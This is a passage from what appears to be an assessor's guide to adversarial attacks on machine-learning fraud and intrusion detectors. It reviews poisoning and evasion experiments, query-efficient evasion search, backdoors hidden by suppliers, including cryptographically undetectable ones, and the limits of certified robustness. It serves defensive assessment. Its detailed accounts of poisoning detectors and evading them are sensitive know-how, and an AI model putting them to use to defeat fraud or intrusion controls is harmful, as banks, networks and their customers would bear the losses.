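In *Fraud Detection Under Siege*, Paladini, Monti and colleagues simulated an attacker who injected very few transactions to poison a fraud detector, whereas Lunghi and colleagues expected poisoning to take a huge number. The study comes from the Politecnico di Milano and shares several authors with the evasion experiment by Carminati and colleagues.

The bank's six detectors used 475,767 transfers from October 2014 to February 2015, with the last two months set aside for the test. The attacker trained an imitation detector on 588,211 transfers from the same bank in 2012 and 2013. The legitimate transfers were real. Frauds made up about 1% of the total, and most of them were synthetic.

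The attacker controlled the accounts of 30 customers and, as in the evasion experiment, sent only transfers that the imitation detector passed. If the bank's detector also passed a transfer, the bank added it to its data as legitimate. The bank retrained its detector every one or two weeks, and the attacker then tried larger amounts. A single flagged transfer froze the customer's account.

Paladini and colleagues also tested a countermeasure. The bank takes real transfers and keeps the amount and time, which an attacker can imitate, but changes details such as the recipient and the connection. It runs these artificial frauds through the detector, adds the undetected ones to the training data with a fraud label, and retrains the detector.

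The table gives the money stolen over two months, in thousands of euros, by an attacker who raised the amounts aggressively while the bank retrained every two weeks.

| Detector | Attacker knows nothing about it | Same, with countermeasure | Attacker knows everything | Same, with countermeasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 65 | 4 | 347 | 127 |
| Active learning | 63 | 55 | 280 | 210 |
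| XGBoost | 265 | 0 | 468 | 146 |
| Neural network | 273 | 151 | 488 | 375 |
| Logistic regression | 239 | 36 | 871 | 361 |
| Support vector machine (a method that draws a boundary between two classes) | 350 | 31 | 1,029 | 162 |

As in the evasion experiment, partial knowledge of the detector did not consistently help the attacker. The countermeasure worked mainly by catching the first theft from each customer, and was less effective against later thefts if it missed the first. It also increased the number of false positives by 13% to 83%, depending on the model.

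Without the countermeasure, the frauds that passed made up only 0.01% to 0.04% of all transfers, or roughly 55 to 200. It is unclear how much of the loss came from poisoning, because Paladini and colleagues did not repeat the attack on a detector that the bank never retrains. Evasion alone might account for much of the money. A large transfer that passes also raises the customer's average at once, which makes the next fraud look less unusual even before any retraining. This may be why retraining weekly and retraining every two weeks led to similar losses in most of the tests.

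Some of the assumptions favour the attacker. No customer notices the missing money for two months, and the attacker has a large dataset from the same bank. But the detectors wrongly flagged 4% to 9% of legitimate transfers, which is more than most banks could tolerate. A bank that allowed fewer false alarms would have missed more of the frauds.

### When a little contamination matters

Every detector misses some attacks, so a little contamination is unavoidable. Often it does little harm.

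Bayram and Cordy (2026), in *Feature-Context Consistency*, tested a detector that learns only from accounts assumed to be legitimate and compares each account with the accounts it deals with. Using data from 153,000 Ethereum cryptocurrency wallets and 11,000 Reddit users, they mixed known fraud into the training data and the data that sets the threshold. Even with 10% fraud in both, the detector caught at least 92% of the fraudulent accounts in three of four simulated attacks, and its false-positive rate stayed at or below 5%.

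The exception was an attack in which the fraudster links an account to the ten best-connected legitimate ones. On Ethereum, the detector caught 80.5% of these accounts when trained on clean data, 68.2% with 5% fraud in the training data and 39.0% with 10%. Detection did not fall at the natural fraud level of 0.8%, and on Reddit even 10% made no difference.

The threshold probably explains part of the drop. The detector flags accounts that look more suspicious than 95% of the reference data, and fraudulent accounts in that data take up some of the top 5%. With 10% fraud in the reference data, the false-positive rate on Ethereum fell from 4.6% to 2.7%, so the threshold had become more lenient. Setting the threshold on trusted data would avoid this.

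Setting the threshold on clean data is not always enough, though. In *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026) did this for 11 anomaly detectors for a water treatment plant and contaminated only the training data. They added attack records equal to 1% of the normal ones and treated them as normal. The F1 scores of four of the five best detectors on clean data fell from 0.85–0.88 to 0.31–0.44. Four other detectors lost less than 0.07 even at 10% contamination.

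Three of the four detectors that failed compare each record with its nearest neighbours in the training data. For these three, Ozbek and colleagues split the records at random, so a record injected into the training data could be almost identical to a test record from a moment later. The result is good evidence that such a detector stops flagging an attack it has learned as normal, but weaker evidence about other attacks.

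One of the stable detectors used PCA, the method that Rubinstein and colleagues had poisoned. The results probably differ because Rubinstein's group designed its traffic to shift PCA's patterns, whereas Ozbek and colleagues added ordinary attack records. A detector that tolerates accidental contamination may still fail against an attacker who chooses what to add, and learning theory shows that any method can withstand only a limited amount of deliberate contamination.

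False labels might do more harm than extra records. *Detecting and Preventing Data Poisoning Attacks on AI Models* (2025) reports that poisoning cut an insurance-fraud model's recall from 88% to 47%, and *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, attributes this drop to flipping 5% of the labels. This comparison needs care because the two recall figures may not come from the same test data. The other published figures imply that about 8% of the test claims were fraudulent before the poisoning and about 20% after it.

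### Defences and what they cost

| Defence | What the organisation does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance records | Keeps the origin and history of every training event | Storage and staff time, with no protection until somebody uses the records |
| Delayed labels | Waits, say, 60 days before treating an undisputed payment as legitimate | The model learns late about new honest behaviour |
| Robust statistics | Uses methods that extreme values cannot pull far, such as a median instead of an average | Often lower detection on clean data |
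| Trusted reference set | Checks a small set of events by hand and uses it for thresholds and tests | Labour, repeated as behaviour changes |
| Influence limits | Caps how many training events one account or participant can supply | Busy honest customers count for less |
| Comparison before release | Runs the old and new versions on the same events and reviews the changed decisions | Slower releases |

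Robust methods have been studied the longest. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009), in *Antidote*, developed a defence for the PCA detector. Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), in *Integrity Attack Case Study*, report that a more robust way of finding the patterns made the detector resilient to poisoning. But according to *Self-contained Data Cleaning for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection* (2026), most such methods require the exact share of contaminated data in advance, which an organisation under attack does not know. Robustness can also be a sign of a weak detector. In the water treatment tests, the detector least affected by contamination missed 42% of attack records even when trained on clean data, compared with 20% for the detector with the highest F1.

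Removing outliers before training did not consistently help in the Milan experiment. The frauds imitated the victims' habits, so they were not outliers.

Influence limits work best when the attacker controls few accounts and needs many records. *Robust Unsupervised Network Intrusion Detection via Federated Learning with Selective Aggregation* (2026) relies on usually only a few of the devices that jointly train its detector being compromised. The Milan attacker, however, made only about two to seven transfers per victim, so a cap of ten per customer would have removed none of them.

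The bank could build a trusted set by asking customers whether they made a payment. At 1 euro per text message, 10,000 answers would cost 10,000 euros. However, a fraudster who controls a customer's phone can also answer the text. Building a trusted set is harder for a network operator, because nobody can be sure that a week of real traffic contains no intruder.

When comparing versions, the organisation should include an old one. In the accounts example, each retraining raises the limit by 20%, which could pass for ordinary growth, but after 15 retrainings the limit is about 15 times as high as in the original version.

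### Retraining quickly or slowly

The intruder in that example needs 15 days if the company retrains daily, 15 weeks if weekly and 15 months if monthly. The intruder has three months under the threat model, so weekly retraining would be just slow enough to keep the attack from finishing in time.

The bank has reasons to retrain often, because both legitimate customers' habits and fraud change. Suppose a new kind of fraud costs 20,000 euros a day until the detector learns to catch it. If the fraud starts at a random point between two retrainings, the average wait for the next one is about 15 days on a monthly schedule and 3.5 days on a weekly one, so the monthly schedule costs about 230,000 euros more. Moving from weekly to daily retraining would save only another three days, and the first disputes may take weeks to arrive however often the bank retrains.

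One compromise is to add confirmed frauds at once and make undisputed payments wait. But if all the newest examples are fraudulent, the model may learn to tell new payments from old ones, a problem Kan and colleagues warned about in testing. To balance the new examples, the bank can add recent payments that customers have confirmed as legitimate. Investigators can also write a temporary rule against a new fraud on the day they discover it, so the bank can respond before changing the training data.

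Experiments offer little guidance on how often to retrain. In the Milan study, retraining weekly rather than every two weeks nearly doubled the neural network's losses against an attacker with full knowledge, but had no such effect on the other detectors. The two intervals are also too close together to show how infrequent retraining needs to be.

### What a buyer can check in a supplied model

The main worry with a bought model is a backdoor, because an ordinary accuracy test will not reveal it. Spelter, Loevenich and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Flow-Based Intrusion Detection*, planted backdoors in a neural network trained on CIC-IDS2018, one of the datasets Campos used. An attack could then pass as legitimate if one feature, such as the time between packets, had a chosen value (the trigger). They emphasise that poisoning 0.001% of the training data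 is enough, but at that level only 28% of password-guessing flows with the trigger passed. At 0.005%, or 500 records in ten million, all of them passed. Performance on clean data barely changed.

They also tested a way to find the trigger. The tester trains a second model on a small set of trusted data, then searches each feature in both models for the smallest change that makes attacks pass. A feature that behaves very differently in the two models is suspect. The second model is necessary because unpoisoned models are also sensitive to some features. In one test, the poisoned feature ranked 21st when they examined the suspect model alone, and first when they compared the two models. In another test, it ranked second, narrowly behind a feature that had not been poisoned.

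Removing the neurons that responded to the trigger, then retraining on clean data, cut the backdoor's success rate to 3% or less at four of five poisoning levels. At the other, 26% of attacks still succeeded. The search for triggers examines one feature at a time, so it may miss a trigger that combines several. Backdoors that no practical test can find are also theoretically possible.

A buyer therefore needs promises from the supplier as well as tests.

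| The buyer can check | The contract has to secure |
|---|---|
| Whether the file matches the supplier's digital signature | Protection of the signing key and of the systems that build the model |
| Recall and false positives on the buyer's own trusted events | A description of where the training data came from and who labelled it |
| Which decisions change between the old and new versions | Notice before every update, and the right to delay it or go back |
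| Whether changing a single feature lets attacks pass, if the product accepts such tests | Permission to run the tests, and access to the model's internals for an independent tester |
| Whether the product sends the buyer's events to the supplier | Limits on how far one customer's data can influence everyone's model |
| Whether known attacks still raise alerts after an update | Prompt notice if the supplier discovers contaminated data |

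A valid signature proves only that nobody has altered the file since the supplier signed it. If the supplier runs the model as an online service and can change it at any time, the buyer's tests may apply to a version that is no longer in use. Supervisors' rules may require contract terms that address some of these risks.

### The minimum record for a training set

Suppose investigators uncover a fraud ring in September and learn that it has been active since March. The bank has to find out which versions of its detector were trained on the ring's payments, and retrain without those payments. It can do that only if it has kept at least the following.

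| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Source and time of each event | A card payment from the bank's own system, 3 March |
| Label, reason and date | Legitimate, because nobody had disputed it by 2 May |
| Who or what set the label, and every later change | An investigator changed it to fraud on 14 September |
| The detector's version, score and decision at the time | Version 12 scored it 0.55 and passed it |
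| Rules for selecting, removing or repeating events | At most ten payments per card in each month |
| Version of the software that computed the features | The release of 20 April |
| Fingerprints of the finished training set and the model | Two codes, stored where the modelling team cannot change them |
| Approval for release | The name of the person who approved version 13, with its comparison against versions 12 and 1 |

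A fingerprint, or hash, is a short code computed from a file. If anyone alters the file, the code no longer matches. The bank also has to keep the data itself, because a fingerprint cannot be used to restore an altered file. Where privacy law requires the bank to delete a payment, the record should note the deletion, since nobody can then rebuild the training set exactly.

An auditor can test the record by picking 50 training events at random and asking the bank to trace each one to its source. The auditor can then ask the bank to rebuild an old version of the model from its records and check that the rebuilt model makes the same decisions as the original.

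## Find out what theory can guarantee under attack

A theorem can cover every attack of a stated kind, including ones nobody has invented yet, whereas audits and attack tests cover only what somebody thought to try. The theorem's guarantee depends on its assumptions holding for the buyer's traffic or payments. Most known theorems are unfavorable to defenders, but an assessor can use them to reject impossible claims and to see which assumptions need protecting.

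### The guarantee behind ordinary learning

Developers expect a model that did well on past events to do well on new ones. The theory behind this is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". Let r(h) be the share of all events that a rule h gets wrong, h* the best rule in the family the developer is choosing from, and ĥ the rule that training picks. With enough training data, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues explain in *SoK* (2016),

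P(|r(h*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

In words, the trained rule's error rate is probably within ε of the best available, and the chance that it isn't is at most δ. Suppose the example bank is choosing among 1,000 candidate rules, and wants ε to be one percentage point and δ to be 5%. A standard formula gives the number of labelled payments that is enough:

n = (2 / ε²) × ln(2 × 1,000 / δ) ≈ 212,000

The bank handles that many payments in about five hours.

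The guarantee assumes that events in training and in use come independently from the same distribution. Barreno and colleagues use the term "stationarity" for the idea that future data will resemble the training data. A fraudster can break the assumption by adjusting payments until they pass, which changes the distribution in use, or by poisoning the training data, which changes the distribution in training. In either case, the guarantee no longer covers the payments the bank receives.

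The guarantee also applies only to average performance across events, so a detector that misses every fraud can still meet it, just as it can still have high accuracy. Papernot and colleagues point out that an attacker may exploit a model's errors on rare events.

### How few attempts an attacker needs

Suppose a fraudster knows that a bank approves a 60-euro payment and refuses an otherwise identical one of 640 euros. The fraudster can locate the threshold to within about 9 euros in six payments by trying the midpoint of the remaining gap each time. Lowd and Meek (2005) showed that an attacker can do something similar when many features matter at once, if the detector is a linear model, which adds up weighted features. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) extended the result to a larger family of detectors in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers*.

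They set a price for moving each feature away from the value the attacker wanted, and add up the prices to get the cost of an attack. An evasion is near-optimal if it costs at most 1 + ε times as much as the cheapest one that exists. One of their theorems covers detectors whose flagged events form a convex region, meaning that the detector also flags anything lying between two flagged events. Suppose there are D features, and the attacker knows that the cheapest evasion costs between a and b. Then the attacker needs at most 2 × D × L queries, where

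L = log₂(log₂(b/a) / log₂(1 + ε)), rounded up

With 20 features, a range of 1 to 1,000 euros and ε = 10%, L is 7, so 280 queries are enough. A refined version of the search needs fewer in the worst case. In the bank's threat model, the fraudster had 200 cards for experiments, which is close enough to 280 that the bank should not rely on keeping the model's weights secret.

The search works because the flagged region is convex. The attacker changes one feature at a time, in both directions, as far as the budget allows, which takes 2 × D queries. If the detector flags all of these events, it must also flag every mixture of them, so no evasion exists within that budget and the attacker needs a bigger one. If one passes, the attacker has found an evasion and can look for one that needs a smaller budget. The attacker never has to map the whole boundary, which could take exponentially many queries.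 Nelson and colleagues also give an efficient method for the case where the events that pass form the convex region, as with an anomaly detector that accepts anything close enough to the average.

The theorem assumes that the detector stays the same during the search, and that the attacker knows its features and can submit any combination of values. Real attackers have less freedom and often less feedback, as in the threat models for the bank and the network. If the attacker measures changes by straight-line distance instead of a weighted sum of the changes to each feature, the search can take exponentially many queries. The theorem also leaves out boosted trees and most neural networks, because their decision regions are rarely convex. A bank that uses these models is still exposed, because attackers can evade detectors that the theorem doesn't cover.

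Nelson and colleagues also proved that no method can guarantee success with fewer queries than D or L, whichever is larger. An attacker may still evade a particular detector on the second attempt, so an assessor should not treat this limit as a safety margin. It does show that adding features increases the attacker's work at most in proportion. With 200 features, the simple search still needs at most 2,800 queries. The assessor can compare these numbers with how many attempts the bank allows before it blocks a device or changes the model.

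### How much contamination any method can survive

In 1988 Kearns and Li found a limit on poisoning that holds for every learning method. To guarantee an error rate of e, the attacker's share of the training data must be below

e / (1 + e)

An error rate of 1% therefore tolerates at most 0.99% corrupted data, and an error rate of 10% at most 9.1%.

The formula can be derived from a small example. Suppose the bank has 10,000 clean training records, and 100 of them are large transfers to new recipients, all labelled as fraud. An attacker adds 100 more such transfers, labelled as legitimate. The bank now has 100 records with each label, and no method can determine which 100 are genuine. If the bank guesses wrong, it misjudges all transfers of this kind, which make up 1% of events. The attacker contributed 100 of the 10,100 training records, or 0.99%.

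The theorem assumes a very strong attacker, who knows the learning method and chooses both the features and the labels of the corrupted records. It also assumes that the bank has no other information about which records to trust. An organisation can escape the limit by obtaining such information. If investigators check even a few of the disputed transfers by hand, the tie disappears. This is a theoretical reason to keep trusted reference sets and provenance records, which a bank or network operator should keep anyway.

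The limit is severe for detectors that must be very precise. The example network can tolerate about one false alert per 67,000 flows. To guarantee an overall error rate that low, the operator would have to keep the attacker's share below about 1 in 67,000, or 149 of a day's ten million flows, but one password-guessing tool can produce 5,000.

A detector can have a backdoor even when poisoning stays below the limit, because Kearns and Li's theorem concerns the error rate over all events, and a backdoor affects only the few that carry its trigger. The backdoor that Spelter and colleagues planted required poisoning only 0.005% of the training data. A vendor can't guarantee a 1% error rate under 5% poisoning against the attacker Kearns and Li assume, unless the product also uses trusted data. A claim of the same error rate under 0.5% poisoning may be correct, but the product could still have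 a backdoor.

### Why a robust detector may be hard to learn

A developer might hope to solve evasion with more data and better training. To make the hope precise, let U(x) be the set of events that an attacker can turn x into. The robust error rate of a rule h is then

P(h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x))

where y is the correct label of the original event. A fraud counts as caught only if the detector flags every version of it that the fraudster could have sent.

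Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro proved in 2019 that, for any set U, enough data can make this error rate small if the family of rules has a finite VC dimension, the same condition that makes ordinary learning possible. (The VC dimension is the largest number of events that the rules can label in every possible way.) But the usual approach of picking the best single rule from the family can fail however much data there is. The method that works combines several rules into one outside the family, and the proof can require an enormous number of examples. So even if a vendor's model is simple and its dataset is large, its training against attacks may have failed.

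Even with enough data, finding a robust detector may take too much computation. Bubeck, Lee, Price and Razenshteyn (2019) constructed a task in which a simple linear rule does well on ordinary events and a robust rule exists, but no efficient algorithm that learns only from averages over the data can find the robust rule. Most standard training methods learn this way. Roughly, the task contains an obvious clue that a small change can erase and a durable clue that is very hard to find. In such a task, good results on ordinary data are no evidence that a robust detector can be found efficiently.

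Gourdeau, Kanade, Kwiatkowska and Worrell, also in 2019, studied rules that resemble signatures, such as "flag the event if features 3, 8 and 20 are all present". Without assumptions about which events are common, no reasonable amount of data can guarantee robust learning, even against an attacker who can change only one yes-or-no feature. When all combinations of features are equally likely, robust learning is possible if the number of features the attacker can change grows no faster than the logarithm of the total number of features, but not if it grows faster. For 1,000 features, the base-2 logarithm is about 10, but this is not an exact limit because the theorem gives only the rate of growth.

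Gourdeau and colleagues count errors differently from Montasser and colleagues, which is why their results seem to conflict. Gourdeau and colleagues compare the model's answer with the truth about the changed event, so the learner has to learn exactly where malicious behaviour begins. Montasser and colleagues keep the original label, which fits stolen cards better, because a payment with a stolen card is still fraud when the amount changes. Assessors should check which definition of error a robustness guarantee uses.

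Nobody has shown that fraud or intrusion detection resembles the hard tasks in these proofs. The theorems rule out a general guarantee that robust training will work, but it could still succeed on a particular network.

### Randomized smoothing

A different approach is to certify individual decisions. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters the model's decision. The most widely applicable method is randomized smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter put into its standard form in 2019. The defender makes many copies of an event, adds random noise to each, lets the model classify them all and takes the majority vote. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that the model flags a noisy copy, with p above one half, then the vote cannot change for any altered event within a distance of

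R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all features.

Suppose the bank makes 200 noisy copies of a fraudulent payment with σ = 0.25, and the model flags all 200. The bank can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.001^(1/200), which is 0.966. Since Φ⁻¹(0.966) is about 1.826, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.826, or 0.456. If the bank made 10,000 copies and the model flagged them all, the radius would rise only to about 0.80.

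The guarantee holds because the noisy copies of two similar events largely overlap. If the model flags nearly all the copies of one payment, it has to flag most of the copies of a payment close to it. This is true of any model, including one whose inner workings nobody understands. The guarantee covers the vote over the copies, not the model on its own, so the bank has to use the vote in live operation and run hundreds of evaluations per payment.

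A certificate can also apply to a wrong decision. If the model confidently passes a fraud, smoothing certifies that it will keep passing that fraud. A useful measure is therefore certified accuracy, the share of test events that the vote classifies correctly with a radius of at least the stated size.

### Why distance fits packets and payments poorly

Researchers developed these certificates mainly for images, where a small distance has a clear meaning. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) gives the example of a fake message from a bank, whose sender can alter the bank's logo only slightly because the victim has to recognise it. But nobody looks at the bytes of a malicious program, so its author can change as many as necessary, provided the program still works.

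The same is true of payments. Suppose the bank measures each feature in standard deviations, and payment amounts have a standard deviation of 100 euros. A radius of 0.456 then covers a change of about 46 euros in the amount if nothing else changes. But the fraudster in the earlier example earned most by cutting the payment from 640 euros to 250, a change of 3.9 standard deviations. The bank would need to add noise of about 214 euros to every payment to cover that change with 200 unanimous copies, which would blur many of the differences the model relies on.

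Distance also adds together changes to features that have no common unit. Zeng and colleagues note that every feature in financial data has an operational meaning. But the distance formula can give the same weight to faking a location, which may take a fraudster no effort, and changing the cardholder's past payments, which is impossible.

A small change to a connection's packets can move a model's input a large distance. If an intruder inserts one dummy packet at the start, every later packet shifts by one position, and a model that reads packet sizes in order receives a very different list of numbers. The certified region also contains many points that no real connection could produce. Including them doesn't make the certificate false, but it uses up radius that the defender needs to cover inputs that real connections could produce.

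### What researchers have certified so far

In the newest result, *More Is Never Less*, Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026) built an Android malware detector whose score cannot fall when somebody adds content to an app. This guarantee does not depend on the distance between the original app and the altered one. Attackers often hide malware by adding harmless code until it outweighs the suspicious parts. Suppose a detector adds 0.9 to an app's score for a suspicious permission and subtracts 0.02 for each harmless feature. After 100 harmless additions, the score has dropped to −1.1 and the app passes. The new model keeps the highest value that any feature produces on each of its internal signals, then adds up the signals with weights that are never negative, so the 0.9 remains however much the attacker adds.

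Researchers call such a detector monotone. The guarantee made earlier monotone detectors perform much worse, because harmless features could no longer lower an app's score. Herzog and colleagues cite one that lost about 13% of its detection rate. They trained their own on apps from 2021, updated it every month and tested it up to the end of 2024, using a collection of 224,965 apps. None of five kinds of attack evaded it, even when the attacker could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code, and it had the highest F1 of all the detectors under attack. The guarantee covers only additions, so an attacker can still lower the score by removing or disguising features. Herzog and colleagues leave such attacks out of scope.

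*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) adds noise only to features that an attacker directly controls, such as the number and size of outgoing packets. The detectors were two language models that read each flow as text. To cover a change of up to 0.05 in all d features at once, the certified radius must be at least 0.05 × √d, which is 0.187 for the 14 controllable features in CIC-IDS-2018. On that dataset, one model correctly classified and certified 69% of flows at this radius, and the other 55%. On HIKARI-2021, the figures were 65% and 100%. On RT-IoT2022, both were below 4% until Li doubled the number of noisy training copies, which raised them to about 65%.

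Those percentages come from only 120 to 168 flows per dataset, with roughly equal numbers from each class. Forty normal flows are too few to show whether a detector meets a limit of one false alert in 67,000. The certificate also assumes all other features stay the same. If an intruder sends larger packets, the flow's bytes per second may change too, and Li's certified set excludes flow rates. The guarantee would therefore not cover many real evasions.

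Certification is also slow. Certifying one dataset with one model at three noise levels took Li one to two hours on a single graphics card. For the 160 flows from CIC-IDS-2018, that is 7.5 to 15 seconds per certificate. Certifying all ten million of the example network's daily flows would take roughly 900 to 1,700 such cards. Smoothing a small model would take much less computation, but the only two tree models Li tried, which were trained without noise, gave uneven results. On CIC-IDS-2018, with a radius of 0.05, XGBoost had a certified accuracy of 53% and LightGBM 37%.

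A certificate can also be wrong. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) calculate a radius of about 0.23 for a file when the model flags 90 of 100 altered copies. They use Cohen's formula, which requires Gaussian noise on every feature that an attacker might change. But their method sets a fifth of the feature groups to zero and adds noise to only a tenth of the remaining features, so the formula does not apply and the radius guarantees nothing. The detector may still be good, since its recall stayed at 99.6% when they corrupted 40% of the feature groups in mutated malware, but that corruption was random rather than designed to get past the vote. An assessor should have somebody check that the product adds the noise the theorem requires.

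Two projects from 2025 replace numerical distance with something closer to what attackers do. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses edit distance, the number of elements inserted, deleted or replaced in a sequence. Instead of adding noise to each copy, it randomly deletes elements at a rate that depends on the sequence's length. One dummy packet would then count as one edit, however many later packets it moves. In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) certify traffic models against padding, delays and dummy packets together. They report stronger guarantees than three earlier methods across six models and two datasets, with little loss of performance on clean traffic.

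Gimenez and colleagues, also in 2025, show that a monotone detector, whose score never falls when a feature rises, is safe if nothing the attacker can do to a program lowers any feature. No sequence of the attacker's actions can then turn a flagged program into one that passes. They also prove a converse, that every robust detector is monotone after the right transformation of its features. Features that satisfy the condition are hard to find. They picked 40 by hand, and a monotone version of gradient boosting resisted every attack, but the area under its ROC curve was 0.762, compared with 0.923 for the ordinary version. With a standard set of several thousand features, many of which an attacker can lower, the monotone model withstood only 73.5% of attacks.

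Older certificates guaranteed robustness only against limited changes to a file. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (2024), certified accuracy fell to zero once the attacker inserted as much content as the file already held, and doubling the size of a malicious file takes its author almost no effort.

For the boosted trees that most large banks use, an exact calculation may be more useful than smoothing. In 2016 Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph expressed the search for the smallest change that evades a set of decision trees as an integer program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software can solve. A tester could hold the cardholder's history constant and let only the fields the fraudster controls vary. The calculation covers one payment at a time and can be very slow for a large model, but it would prove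 that no smaller change to that payment evades the model under those constraints.

### A guarantee for the example network

The idea behind monotone detectors also works without a learned model. Suppose a company adds up the data each of its computers has sent to unfamiliar addresses abroad over the past 90 days. An intruder cannot lower this total by splitting the customer database into small pieces, sending it at night or hiding it among harmless connections. If the database is still 600 megabytes after compression and the company investigates every total above 500 megabytes, nobody can send the whole database from one computer to such addresses within 90 days without triggering an investigation.

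The intruder could avoid those conditions by moving the file to another computer first, using a familiar cloud service or taking longer than 90 days. If the limit increases automatically with past traffic, the intruder can also raise it by sending junk data. But these are specific weaknesses the operator can look for, which is more than most evasion tests provide.

The bank can apply the same reasoning to its features. A fraudster can lower the ratio of a payment to the card's monthly average by first making a few medium-sized purchases. But extra purchases can only raise the total spent at unfamiliar shops in the past day.

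### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir proved in 2022 that a dishonest supplier can hide a backdoor from every practical test, given standard assumptions in cryptography. One of their constructions uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anybody can check. The supplier makes the model check whether certain unimportant digits of an event contain a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the answer the supplier wants. Otherwise it gives the same answer as the model without the backdoor. A tester who can only submit events would have to forge a signature to find an event on which the two models differ.

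A buyer who has the model file might notice the code that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction, for certain neural networks that start from random weights. The supplier draws those weights from a secretly skewed distribution. Even with full access to the weights and the training data, a buyer could tell the skewed weights from ordinary ones only by solving a problem that cryptographers believe to be very hard.

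The theorem applies only to a supplier who controls the training. It shows that such backdoors are possible but gives no evidence that anyone has sold one. The signature version needs an input large enough to hold the signature. A payment amount of up to 10,000 euros, in cents, holds about 20 bits, while a common type of signature takes 512. This kind of backdoor is therefore easier to hide in a detector that reads whole files or long text fields than in a model that takes a few numbers per payment. The second construction does not cover boosted trees and covers only some neural networks.

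An assessor therefore needs evidence about who trained the model and how, however much they test it, unless the buyer retrains it on trusted data.

It may be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it, as Goldwasser, Shafer, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan showed in 2024 for some kinds of task. If the correct score is a weighted sum of the features, the buyer can score an event x by picking random numbers r, running the model on x + r and on r, and subtracting the second output from the first. For a weighted sum, the result equals the score of x. Neither input contains the trigger hidden in x, so neither activates the backdoor. The method also works for polynomials, and another method, which needs more computation, cleans the whole model if the correct answers depend mostly on a few simple patterns. Nobody has shown that fraud or intrusions have such a structure.

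Smoothing also helps a little. If the buyer adds the noise and counts the votes, the certificate holds even for a model with a backdoor, so a trigger smaller than the certified radius cannot change the decision, though a larger one still can. Researchers have proposed other certified defences for the same reason they turned to certificates against evasion, which is that attackers and defenders are in an arms race and advanced backdoor attacks easily bypass existing defences, according to *Cert-SSB* (2025).

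### Whether theory has to come before deployment

Some people think nobody should deploy a learned detector against adversaries until a theory explains when it will fail. Their best evidence is how many published defences have failed against adaptive attacks. Withstanding a hundred test attacks is weak evidence that a detector will withstand the next one, because a test covers only a sample of attacks and an attacker searches for one that works. The field has also had twenty years to develop such a theory. Barreno and colleagues called their own list of defences speculative in 2006, and the strongest certificates for network traffic still cover only small changes to a few features.

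The fair comparison for a learned detector is whatever the organisation would use instead, usually a set of handwritten rules. Most of those have no proofs of robustness either, and an attacker can get past many signatures by changing one byte. If a bank refused to use anything without a theory of its failures, it would have to switch off most of its existing controls and let more fraud through.

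Defenders of early deployment also argue that detectors might come to be trusted the way encryption is, without a proof of security. Nobody has proved that AES, the most widely used cipher, is secure. The US government chose it in 2000 after a public contest with 15 candidates, and people trust it because it has survived decades of attempts to break it.

The comparison with AES has limits. AES has stayed the same since 2000, so every failed attack adds to the evidence that it is secure, whereas a bank that retrains its detector every month has to start collecting evidence again with each version. Cryptographers also agree on exactly what counts as breaking a cipher, and they publish the whole design because security depends only on a key that users can replace. A detector has no such key, so if a fraudster learns its threshold, the bank has to change the detector itself. Public attack could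 still provide useful evidence about a fixed training method or a shared product, but few vendors invite it.

The better argument for deploying without a full theory is that other controls can limit the damage. If a card has a daily limit of 500 euros, a thief can spend at most 500 euros a day with it, however badly the detector fails, and proving this requires no learning theory. Combining detectors can also help. Yan and colleagues pair their certified model, which withstands small changes to the traffic, with an anomaly detector meant to catch changes large enough to look abnormal. They report consistently high defence rates against both weak and strong attacks. Some changes may still be too large for the certificate and too small for the anomaly detector, so a tester should concentrate on that range.

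Requiring a theoretical guarantee for every detector is therefore too strict. It would block a detector that only adds alerts to an analyst's list, even though evading it leaves the company about as well protected as it was without the detector, provided the analysts still investigate what the old rules find. The requirement is reasonable when the organisation plans to remove other controls because it trusts the detector, or when one failure could cause a loss that nothing else limits. In those cases the assessor should ask for a bound, and if the detector cannot have one, another control has to provide it, as the card limit does.

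The table sorts the main failures by what an assessor can obtain today.

| Failure | Best available evidence | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Small numerical changes to an event | A bound for each event | The vote uses the noise that the theorem requires, and the attacker changes only the certified features |
| Hiding an attack by adding harmless content | A bound on any amount of content | The detector is monotone, and the attacker cannot remove or disguise features |
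| Loss from one stolen card | A bound in euros | The bank enforces a spending limit separately from the detector |
| Training on too much corrupted data | A limit beyond which no method can guarantee success | The data below that limit may still contain a backdoor |
| Evasion with real payments or packets | Tests | Attackers have many options, and distance describes them badly |
| Slow poisoning through retraining | Tests, including comparisons with old versions | The effect depends on the model, the labels and the attacker's patience |
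| A simple backdoor trigger in one feature | Tests against a model trained on trusted data | A trigger that combines several features may escape the search |
| A cryptographic backdoor from the supplier | Neither a bound nor a reliable test | Finding it would mean breaking the cryptography |
| An attack outside the threat model | Neither | Nobody has described what to test or prove |
| The error rate today, before labels arrive | Neither, without further assumptions | Unlabelled events alone cannot show whether the link between features and fraud has changed |

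## Decide which actions the detector may take without human review

Nobody can measure how many mistakes a detector is making today, because the labels that would show them have not arrived. A bank that lets its detector refuse payments without human review has to rely on older evidence, and it stops receiving some new evidence once the refusals begin.

### The outcome of a refused payment

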